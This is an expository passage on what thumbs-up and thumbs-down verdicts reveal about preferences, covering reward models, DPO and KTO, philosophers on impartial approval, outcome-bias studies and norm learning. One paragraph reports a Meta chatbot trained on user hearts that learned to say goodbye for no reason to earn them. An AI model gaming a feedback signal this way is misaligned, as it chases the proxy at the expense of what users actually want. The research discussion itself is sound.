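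Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a reason to doubt that link. They point out that people will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with the mistake nearly 100% of the time, and will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice about as often. A learner that infers importance from these rates will assign the same importance to the spelling mistake as to the dangerous advice. Similarly, Vera might approve almost every time a driver signals before turning and almost every time a driver brakes for a child.

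Whether this matters depends on what the learner has to decide. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best answer to one question, or the best road for one trip, but not for deciding whether an improvement in one place justifies a loss in another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the language model a person would like best. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100, and another makes two small improvements elsewhere, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better overall. A thumbs-up also leaves out how much an answer is worth, because it counts the same for an answer that saves a life as for one that is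 only neatly written.

Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and labellers reported that each took only 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. This indicates that the amounts contain information about how strong preferences are. It doesn't show that they measure utility accurately, since nobody paid and the model was tested on the same kind of stated amounts it was trained on.

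The baseline causes a different problem. If b stands for r(expected act), the chance of approval is σ(β × [r(act) − b]). Vera would give the same verdicts if she valued every drive 5 points more and b were also 5 points higher, so the learner can't tell the two cases apart. This is harmless as long as b stays fixed, because a utility function has no natural zero and b cancels out when the learner compares two acts.

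The learner can infer the wrong utility when it is wrong about b. Suppose Vera is in a hurry and expected Otto to take a farm track, which is worth 2 less to her than the slow road. She will approve of the slow road with probability 0.88, the same as a safety-minded Vera who expected the fast road. A learner that mistakenly assumes she expected the fast road will count each approval as evidence that she is safety-minded, and after three approvals it will be 97% sure of this, wrongly. It could avoid the mistake by asking her beforehand which way she thinks Otto will go, or by asking her to compare two recorded drives instead.

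People also differ in how generous they are, which has the same effect as a different b. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used features of the text and workers' mouse and eye movements to predict the scores from 1 to 5 that the workers gave to single chatbot responses, but explained only about 5% of the variation. The paper suggests that each worker may lean towards high or low scores, and reports that workers rarely changed their score within a session. To get more information, the researchers asked people to compare each response with the previous one, but this introduced another bias, towards the current response, which people preferred in 70% of cases.

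Finally, the learner can't infer the sign of β from verdicts. Suppose β is −1 and Vera prefers the fast road by 2. She then tends to say "good" about what she dislikes, and β times the difference is (−1) × (−2) = 2. The product is the same for a sincere Vera who wants safety, so no number of verdicts would distinguish the two. Jeon and colleagues exclude the reversed Vera by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, a sensible assumption that the learner couldn't have got from Vera's verdicts.

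### The argument that behaviour never reveals preferences by itself

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider everything a person does, including giving verdicts, and argue as follows.

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases and all. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π.
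2. Observation can reveal at most π. Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know π completely, so that it can predict everything the person does and has nothing left to observe.
3. Every possible reward function fits π if it comes with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces π regardless.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the right pair of planner and reward function.
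5. The learner therefore needs assumptions about planners or reward functions that it can't obtain from observation.

A preference for simplicity usually makes learning possible despite results of this kind, so the claim that it fails here needs the most support. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits π contains enough information to compute π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines of code will turn π into an absurd pair that also fits. In Vera's case, one absurd pair describes a woman who wants nothing and says "good" by reflex. Another describes a woman who wants only to say exactly the words she says, and does so perfectly.

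They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function yields a pair that fits just as well as the original and is about as simple. Under the reversed pair, Vera likes danger and praises what she dislikes.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could devise a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They also only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. The result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. It is also more worrying, because a learner that acted on the reversed pair would do the opposite of what Vera wants.

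People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a learner given a few of these could infer the rest from data. One reply to the argument is that a designer can build in assumptions about human psychology and justify them without relying on Vera's verdicts. For example, English speakers use "good" for things they favour. In the dog-training experiments, researchers told participants what the dog should do, which let the researchers see how verdicts depended on a known goal.

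The reply shows that a designer can have good reasons for an observation model, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Speaking English and taking part in experiments are also behaviour, and a stubborn sceptic could suppose that the participants secretly wanted the dog in the garden and punished what they liked. To rule this out, the designer has to assume that people mostly try to do what they have agreed to do and mostly praise what they like. The theorem gives no reason to doubt either assumption, only to accept that somebody has to make them, because data alone can't establish them.

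The sign of β is also easier to determine than the rest of Vera's planner. A learner needs to know much more, including what she notices and which biases affect her. One suggestion is to treat human biases as efficient uses of a limited brain in the environments where people evolved, and to work out the planner from that. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

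### Reward models for thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The simplest way to learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer is a *logistic reward model*. It gives a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and predicts

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(x, y) − δ).

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the thumbs up and thumbs down that people gave. The constant δ replaces r(expected act), and the model has no separate β because the unit of the scores is arbitrary.

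However, companies more often train on comparisons, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which predicts that a person will prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). This is Vera's formula with a response the person has actually seen in place of the one she expected.

Comparisons and single verdicts are close enough that training on one partly achieves the other. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. For a preferred response with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, the training error, or *loss*, is −log σ(r₁ − r₂). A logistic model that sees the same two responses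 as one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, with δ at 0, has the loss −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂). Jung and colleagues prove that this second loss is always larger:

(1 + e⁻ʳ¹)(1 + eʳ²) = 1 + e^(r₂ − r₁) + e⁻ʳ¹ + eʳ².

The logarithm of the left side is the loss on single verdicts. The logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the loss on the comparison. The last two terms are always positive, so the loss on single verdicts is always larger than the loss on the comparison, and training that makes the first small makes the second small too. The gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is halfway between the two scores, so Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average score of approved responses and the average score of disapproved ones.

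The proof assumes that approvals and disapprovals come from the same prompts. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up will be about writing and most thumbs-down about code, and the model may learn to favour writing instead of good answers. Jung and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to a thumbs-down on the kind of prompt that usually earns a thumbs-up.

Engineers at Meta trained a logistic reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a user of their chatbot would respond to a message with a heart (Han, Chen et al., 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users did so for only about 0.1% of messages, so the engineers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. This adds roughly 4.7 to every score before the logistic function is applied, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, as a shift in the baseline would. Across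 ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts.

Accurate predictions of verdicts can still be poor measures of what people want. When the researchers trained the chatbot to score highly, hearts rose by up to 28%, but the version that received the most hearts began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In terms of Vera's formula, people seem to have praised more freely at the end of a conversation, and the model attributed the difference to the word "bye".

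### KTO and its reference point

*Kahneman–Tversky optimization*, or KTO, trains a language model directly on single verdicts and uses the baseline explicitly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases this on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

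KTO measures the reward of a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from the start. The reference point z₀ is the average of this reward over the responses that the model would now give. The value of a response is then

- σ(β × [r(x, y) − z₀]) if the person approved of it, and
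- σ(β × [z₀ − r(x, y)]) if the person disapproved.

Training increases the average value. Designers can weight disapproval more heavily to imitate people's aversion to losses, but the default weights are equal. The β in these formulas occupies the same place as the β in Vera's formula, but it describes attitudes to risk rather than how reliable a person's verdicts are.

Calculating z₀ exactly would take too long, because the model would have to generate many new responses. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with 0. They accept that this estimate is biased but argue that a person's own reference point would be biased too, since people give too much weight to the responses they have judged recently. Removing the reference point lowered the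 model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on a test of school mathematics and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

KTO calculates its reference point, z₀, from the model's behaviour, without measuring what any person expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe z₀ as the expected reward "from the human's perspective", and it does resemble Vera's expectation in that it can rise as the model improves, just as she will come to expect more of Otto if he drives better. But KTO uses the same z₀ for a strict user and a lenient one, and for every prompt in the batch. A learner that treated Vera this way would guess her expectations from how Otto drives in general, including on routes to other places.

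The reference point also has a different role in KTO than in Vera's formula. In Vera's formula, what she expected determines what her approval implies about her utility, and approval of a drive she fully expected is no evidence. In KTO, a thumbs-up always pushes the model towards the response, and z₀ affects only how hard it pushes. The push is strongest when r(x, y) equals z₀, because both are the model's current estimates, and when they are equal, the model has not yet learned whether the response is better than average. When the two are far apart, KTO treats the example as either already learned or too hard to learn, and the example has little effect. The reference point is therefore useful for training, but the improvement in test scores is not evidence that it matches anyone's expectations.

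### Single verdicts against comparisons

In principle, comparisons and verdicts each provide information that the other lacks. A comparison identifies the baseline, but it doesn't show whether either response was any good. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if a person valued every response to one prompt more highly by the same amount, the person's comparisons would stay the same, but the responses' values relative to a fixed reference point would change. If Vera dislikes two drives but prefers one of them, a learner can't infer her dislike from that preference alone.

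The experimental results are mixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on the model Mistral-7B, using one response per prompt and 72% less data than DPO. An AI judge preferred KTO's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO's, though the margins of error overlap. Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on a dataset from Anthropic. Their logistic method with a well-chosen δ did better than DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset they tried.

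In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on the same responses, presented either as comparisons or with separate "preferred" and "non-preferred" labels. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an AI judge preferred each model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. RDRO is the paper's own method for single labels, and SimPO is another method for comparisons.

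| Model | KTO (single labels) | RDRO (single labels) | DPO (comparisons) | SimPO (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 8.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 12.8 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 13.9 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Comparisons worked better than single labels on both Qwen models but worse on the smaller Llama model. On the larger Llama model, the result depended on the method. RDRO also assumes that people approve of the same share of responses for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, but misjudging the share did little harm in their tests.

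These experiments are weaker evidence about real approval than they seem. Takahashi and colleagues obtained the single labels in the table by splitting up comparisons, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in most of their tests. A "preferred" label therefore means that the response beat one particular rival, which is hidden from the learner. The experiments measure how much worse a learner does without information about the rival. They don't measure how well it would do with verdicts from people who had seen only one response and judged it against their own expectations.

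Asking people for comparisons also has drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, found that comparisons magnify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, while separate scores can miss subtle differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add in *RLBFF* that comparisons are unnatural in most places where people give written feedback online. For example, a restaurant review usually describes one restaurant and seldom compares it with another by name.

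Wang and colleagues made single verdicts more precise by attaching a reason to each one. They used a language model to turn people's written comments on individual responses into yes-or-no judgements on stated principles, such as whether a piece of code was readable. They kept only the principles that several people had commented on, about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million. Reward models trained on these judgements could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data.

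A thumbs-up alone does not indicate the principle behind it. Wang and colleagues note that the comment with the most votes is the funniest on some internet forums, but tends to be the most correct on a question-and-answer site for mathematics. A learner that sees only the votes would need to know which site they came from to infer what the voters approved of.

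## Whether a verdict expresses the evaluator's own wants

The second premise of the argument is that Vera's verdict expresses what she wants. Whether it does depends on what "wants" means and on which feature of the drive she was judging. She may have called the detour "good" because she enjoyed the quiet street, because she thought it better for the children although it made her late, or because she noticed that Otto obeyed a sign. A learner can misjudge her reason even if it knows exactly what she compared the detour with.

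### Liking, wanting and approving

*Liking* something means taking pleasure in it, *wanting* it means feeling drawn to get it, and *approving* of it means judging it good or right. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that traces liking and wanting to different processes in the brain. Some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. In one experiment Sotala describes, rats that normally dislike intense salt began to want it when their bodies ran short of salt, before they had tasted it in that state and learned that they now enjoyed it.

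Approval can differ from both wanting and enjoying. A smoker may crave cigarettes, no longer enjoy them, and disapprove of smoking. Vera may enjoy a fast ride and urge Otto to hurry whenever she is late, yet still think he ought to slow down near the school. If she says "good" when he slows down, the learner has evidence of what she approves of, but it can't safely predict that she will enjoy the slower trip or that she would choose it herself on a busy morning.

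Smiles and reports of enjoyment are the best evidence of liking, choices are the best evidence of wanting, and considered statements are the best evidence of approving. A thumbs-up could express any of these three attitudes. The hearts that users of Meta's chatbot left at the end of pleasant conversations probably expressed liking more than approval.

### Judging from a general point of view

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that moral approval differs by its nature from personal preference. He observed that a man who calls someone "my enemy" speaks for himself, while a man who calls the same person "vicious" expects others to agree, and so has to set aside his own situation. People's situations differ and keep changing, so they would constantly contradict one another if everyone judged from their own. Hume thought people therefore learn to judge from a "general" point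 of view, by considering how a person's character affects those around that person.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in their position and find that we share their feelings. To correct for bias, we ask how an *impartial spectator* would respond, someone who understands the situation but has no stake in it. Smith gave the example of a man in Europe who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. A learner that inferred his utility from how he slept would rank the loss of the finger as worse, while one that asked for his verdict would rank the earthquake as worse.

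For Hume, approval mostly follows how useful and agreeable a trait is to the people it affects, so Vera's "good" is evidence of what she thinks is good for them. Smith thought usefulness came second to whether the actor's motive suited the situation, which would make her "good" more directly evidence of which motives she finds fitting.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the impartial standpoint a mathematical form. A person's *subjective preferences* are the ones they actually have, including any concern for other people. Their *ethical preferences* are the ones they would have if they were equally likely to end up as any member of society, with that member's circumstances and tastes. A person who maximises expected utility under these conditions ranks states of society by the average

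W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

where each U is one member's utility. Harsanyi saw no contradiction in someone who morally condemns an unequal distribution of income, benefits from it, and still prefers it. In such a case the person's verdict and their subjective preferences conflict, although both are sincere.

These accounts describe moral judgement done properly, but actual verdicts are often partial. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people judged the same wrong less harshly when a friend or relative had committed it. The learner therefore can't assume either that Vera's "good" is impartial or that she was thinking of herself.

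### How much one approval reveals

Suppose an act costs Vera 1 and gives other people 3. If w is the weight she gives to others' gains relative to her own, and she compares the act with nothing happening, she approves when

−1 + 3w > 0.

If we ignore random error, Vera's approval shows that w exceeds 1/3, but nothing more about her own interests. The act made her worse off by 1 whatever she said about it. A learner that took "good" to mean "good for Vera" would wrongly infer that the act made her better off.

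Further verdicts can narrow the range. If she disapproves of an act in which she loses 1 and others gain 2, then w is below 1/2. In general, if she approves of an act in which she loses c and others gain g, then w is greater than c/g. The learner needs to know c to use this rule. If it knows only that others gained 3, her approval implies that c is less than 3w, which fits a generous Vera who lost a lot as well as it fits a less generous Vera who lost little.

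She may also weigh other people's payoffs differently in her verdicts than in her choices. When people divided money in the experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. With w at 1/9, the act is worth −1 + 3/9, or about −0.67, so a person like this wouldn't choose it. The comparison is rough, because the study's utility function also includes aversion to inequality and doesn't treat payoffs as additive. Harsanyi's impartial judge, by contrast, gives everyone equal weight, so w is 1 and the act is worth +2.

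A learner can consider two hypotheses, that Vera spoke as an impartial judge or that she spoke as an ordinary chooser. With β = 1, the logistic formula gives the impartial judge a 0.88 chance of approving and the ordinary chooser a 0.34 chance. If the learner starts from even odds, one approval raises the probability that she judged impartially to about 72%.

If the evaluator judged impartially, by averaging everyone's utilities, the learner finds out little about her in particular from her verdict. Any impartial judge who agreed with her about the facts and about everyone's utilities would have given the same verdict. Her own tastes count in the average only as one person's among n, so in a large society her approval would hardly reveal them.

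### Cars that people approve of and would rather not buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked the same people for moral verdicts and for personal wants. They ran six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that can save pedestrians only by sacrificing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians, and approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

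The fourth survey shows the conflict most clearly. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with other cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. The program that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. A program that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three, so participants didn't object to sacrificing one life for ten in general, but they were less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

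The conflict was stronger when people imagined a family member in the car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else. Those who imagined a relative still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants' median likelihood of buying a car was 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and their relative.

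The 50 points for other people's cars are not evidence of altruism, because a completely selfish person would want everyone else to own a self-sacrificing car. Everyone who answered is sometimes a pedestrian, and such a car makes the street safer for pedestrians at its passenger's expense. If Vera praises Otto's car for being ready to sacrifice him, the learner has to consider that she may be thinking of her own safety on the pavement.

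People can also approve of an act without wanting to make it compulsory. The 376 participants in the fifth survey gave the sacrifice a median moral rating of 70 out of 100, but on average they leaned against enforcing it by law in every scenario, even when an algorithm would save ten lives. In the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

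All of these answers were hypothetical, and people's stated intentions to buy a product that hardly anyone had used in 2015 are weak evidence of what they would do. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes to a new issue may change. But the same people gave both answers about the same cars, so differences in taste between samples can't explain the gap. A learner that used moral approval to decide which car to order for these participants would often have ordered one they didn't want.

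### The outcome, the decision, the intention and the rule

Even when Vera judges only for herself, her verdict may be about any of several features of what Otto did. If she says "good" after he takes the detour, she might mean any of the following.

| What Vera judges | Her reason for "good" | What the learner can infer about her utility |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Nobody got hurt | She prefers trips without injuries |
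| The decision, given what Otto knew | The detour was the safer bet | How she weighs minutes against risk |
| Otto's intention or character | He was thinking of the children | She values considerate drivers |
| Conformity to a rule | A sign forbids through traffic by the school | She wants drivers to obey the sign, for whatever reason |

The learner usually needs the information in the second row, because it can use the trade-off between time and risk to predict what Vera would think of other routes. Psychologists have tested how well people separate such judgements.

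Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher than identical decisions that turned out badly, an effect psychologists call *outcome bias*.

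Each student had rated both versions of every pair, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure.

Suppose the patient's death is worth 0 to the evaluator, a successful operation 1, and life without the operation u. With an 8% risk of death, operating has an expected value of 0.92. If the evaluator disapproves of the decision itself, u must be above 0.92, so she thinks the pain and the lost years are worth bearing to avoid that risk. If she is only reacting to the death, her disapproval shows that she would have preferred the man to live, which the learner could have guessed. A learner that confuses the two will infer that people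 are very cautious from verdicts given after a disaster, and that they are bold from verdicts given after a success.

Baron and Hershey regard the effect as an error, because the students knew everything the physician knew. They accept that outcomes can be useful evidence in ordinary life, where a judge often doesn't know what the actor knew and a bad result suggests a careless choice. Most participants in the replication didn't see it as an error. On a five-point scale, their average answer to whether they should take the outcome into account was above 4, and only 44 people leaned towards saying that they should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71 against 0.96). So some people apparently judge the outcome on purpose, while others are influenced by it even though they lean towards thinking it shouldn't count.

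The wording of a verdict partly indicates what it is about. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used stories that separately varied what a person believed, what she desired and what happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn the partner's hand or doesn't, she either expects the heat to reach it or doesn't, and the partner either suffers a burn or lets go in time. The study used eight such settings, and 160 people answered each question about them. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

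| Question | What she believed | What she desired | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

"That was wrong" is therefore mainly a comment on the actor's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend substantially on the result. These percentages come from stories in which the narrator states everyone's thoughts, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a passenger's remarks about a driver.

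Another of Cushman's experiments shows the risk of treating blame as a measure of how bad an outcome was. Cushman changed the stories so that when Jenny failed to burn her partner, the partner picked up a different piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. People who had tried and failed to cause harm received less blame and punishment than in the original stories, where nobody got hurt. A utility function over outcomes fitted to these ratings would therefore rank the partner being burned above nobody being hurt.

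Praise seems to work differently from blame. Kupfer and colleagues report that people assign much less blame for a result the person couldn't control, but don't reduce praise in a similar way, and that intention matters more to blame than to praise. If this holds for Vera, she will sometimes say "good" when Otto was just lucky, while her "bad" will more often depend on what she thinks he meant to do. The learner would then need separate observation models for approval and disapproval.

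People can also approve of an act but think badly of the person who did it. In one study in the review, participants thought it right to kill one person to save others but had a negative view of the character of someone who wanted to do it. In another, a driver had an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. Participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver hiding cocaine, although the driving and the accident were the same.

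### Finding out which feature the evaluator judged

A learner can look for cases in which one possible object of a verdict is present without the others. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot whose user is upset after dropping a cup of coffee. The user may care about the cup or about the coffee. If the robot later sees that the user doesn't mind dropping an empty cup, it can rule out the cup and conclude that the earlier distress was about the coffee. The paper proposes a formal logic for this kind of elimination but includes no experiment with real users.

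The same method works on verdicts. If Vera approves when Otto signals a turn on a road that is empty for miles, she is probably not judging the outcome, since the signal could not have affected anyone. If she praises him for avoiding the school on a public holiday, when he had forgotten it was closed, she is probably judging his intention. Some of these cases are rare, so a learner might do better to describe them to Vera and ask her about them.

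Representing why a person values something also helps. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they care about. A flu shot, for example, has value because it lowers the risk of flu. If signalling has no value in itself for Vera, it should have no value to her on an empty road. Her approval of it there suggests that she cares about the rule or the habit for its own sake, or believes that drivers who skip signals on empty roads will skip them on busy ones.

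### Learning what a community approves of

Another problem is that people often enforce rules they would not have chosen. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial agents that learn a community's norms from its punishments. In the simulations, an agent can express disapproval of another by zapping it with a beam, which freezes it for a while. A second zap soon afterwards carries a heavy penalty. Not zapping an agent within range counts as approval. Every agent can see the record of these events.

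Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a program that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what the agent sees another agent doing. It is trained much like the logistic reward model for thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The agent then receives a small internal bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove, and an internal penalty for zapping when the classifier doesn't predict disapproval. The agent also learns to avoid being zapped. Patterns of disapproval that began by chance grow stronger as more agents join in.

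One of the simulated worlds contains berry patches that agents can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone gains if the agents agree on a colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. In 20 runs, groups with the norm-learning system coordinated better and got more reward on average than groups without it, even counting the reward lost through punishment. But some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents continued to enforce it.

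A learner that took these verdicts as evidence of individual utility would conclude that the agents in such a group love blue berries, and it would be wrong about every one of them. The classifier predicts what the group will punish, and an agent can do this perfectly without knowing what any member likes to eat.

The disapproval may even be in the interest of an agent that dislikes the norm. A simplified version of the berry world shows how. Suppose the harvest of each colour is proportional to the square of its share of the field, because a larger share means both more patches and faster growth. If x is the share planted red and the rest is blue, the harvest is worth

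2x² + (1 − x)²

to an agent that prefers red. An all-blue field is worth 1 to it and an all-red field is worth 2, but a field that is half red and half blue is worth only 0.75. The value stays below 1 until red covers two-thirds of the field. An agent that loves red therefore has a reason to disapprove when a neighbour replants a few blue patches in red, unless it expects most of the others to follow. Its verdict shows that it prefers an all-blue field to a mostly blue one, and the learner can't infer from this how it ranks blue against red.

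Traffic rules work the same way. Vera would be furious if Otto drove on the wrong side of the road, but we couldn't infer from her anger whether she would rather live in a country that drives on the left or the right. Norms can also be worse than arbitrary. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms sometimes preserve inefficient economies or discriminate unfairly against groups, and members of a society may still punish people who violate them.

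Learning norms is still useful. A self-driving car that enters a new city needs to know what local drivers will honk at, whatever their private tastes, and public sanctions are good evidence of that. But when Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning throughout training, the gains in one of their simulated worlds appeared early and then faded. They suggest that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers may have stopped receiving examples of it and lost the ability to predict the group's disapproval.

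### Interests or considered judgement

A designer has to decide whether the learner should estimate what is good for Vera or what she would judge to be good on reflection.

The case for interests is strongest when a system serves many people. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes a 1982 statement of Harsanyi's utilitarian theory, which builds social utility out of individual utilities and defines each person's utility by "his personal preferences". Moral judgement enters when someone combines the utilities, and if each person's utility already includes it, some people count twice. For example, suppose a proposal raises the utility of Vera's friend by 3 and lowers a stranger's by 4. The total is −1, so the system should reject it. If the system also counts Vera's concern for her friend, with a weight of 1/2, it adds 1.5 and the total becomes +0.5. The system then accepts the proposal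 at the stranger's expense because nobody in the data cares about the stranger.

Ng (1999) makes a slightly different distinction, arguing that a social decision should ignore a person's bare concern that others be happy but include any happiness the person gets from seeing them happy. If Vera's day is better because the children are safe, that improvement is part of her own welfare and belongs in the sum.

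Sotala's preliminary conjecture is that a system should aim at liking rather than wanting, because the values that matter most to people involve enjoyment, while wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Aiming at liking would protect an addict from a system that supplies whatever the addict craves, but it would ignore Vera's reasons for approving of things she will never experience, such as the safety of a school after she has left town.

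The case for considered judgement begins with the same addict, who may wish not to want the drug. Someone who asks for help with quitting has told the system which of their conflicting motives they want it to serve. De Font-Reaulx raises the related case of a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it to be harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Considered judgement can also cover what a system does to others on its user's behalf. A self-driving car that served only its owner's interests would protect its passengers however much it harmed pedestrians, and most of the participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys thought that immoral. Their verdicts limit the pursuit of their own interests, and a learner that filtered out everything irrelevant to their welfare would miss that limit.

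A defender of interests can reply that the limit should come from counting the pedestrians' interests too. That is a good reply for a system that knows everyone's utilities and can compare them, but Otto's car can learn only from Vera's remarks, and her judgement about the children is some of the best evidence it has of how much their safety should count.

The better target therefore depends on the decision. When an act affects only Vera, the system should usually follow her interests, using her considered judgement to choose between conflicting motives. When a system acting for one person affects other people, it also needs that person's moral judgement. When a system adds up the wants of many people, it should keep their interests separate from their opinions about one another, and use those opinions, if at all, only to decide how to add up the interests.

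Ordinary verdicts mix self-interest with impartial judgement, and many are given without reflection. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people under mental strain recognised that a harm was accidental but still judged it more harshly than others did. A thumbs-up given in half a second may differ in a similar way from what the same person would say after some thought. Designers can get cleaner evidence by changing the question, as Bonnefon and colleagues did. Vera may give three different answers to "Was that the right thing to do?", "Are you glad that he did it?" and "Would you want your own car to do it?", and the learner can't tell from a single "good" which question she was answering.

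## Silence and selective expression

Vera says nothing about most of Otto's drives. People are more likely to speak up when something has pleased or annoyed them. *Selective expression* means that whether someone gives a verdict on an action depends on what they think of it. If Vera does this, her verdicts are not a fair sample of her judgements, and her silence is also evidence. A learner could safely discard the drives she doesn't comment on if she commented at random, for example by flipping a coin at the end of each trip.

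### What silence reveals

Suppose Otto makes 1,000 drives, and Vera thinks 800 are good and 200 are bad. She praises 2% of the good ones and criticises 10% of the bad ones.

| | Good drives | Bad drives | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera comments | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Vera says nothing | 784 | 180 | 81% |
| All drives | 800 | 200 | 80% |

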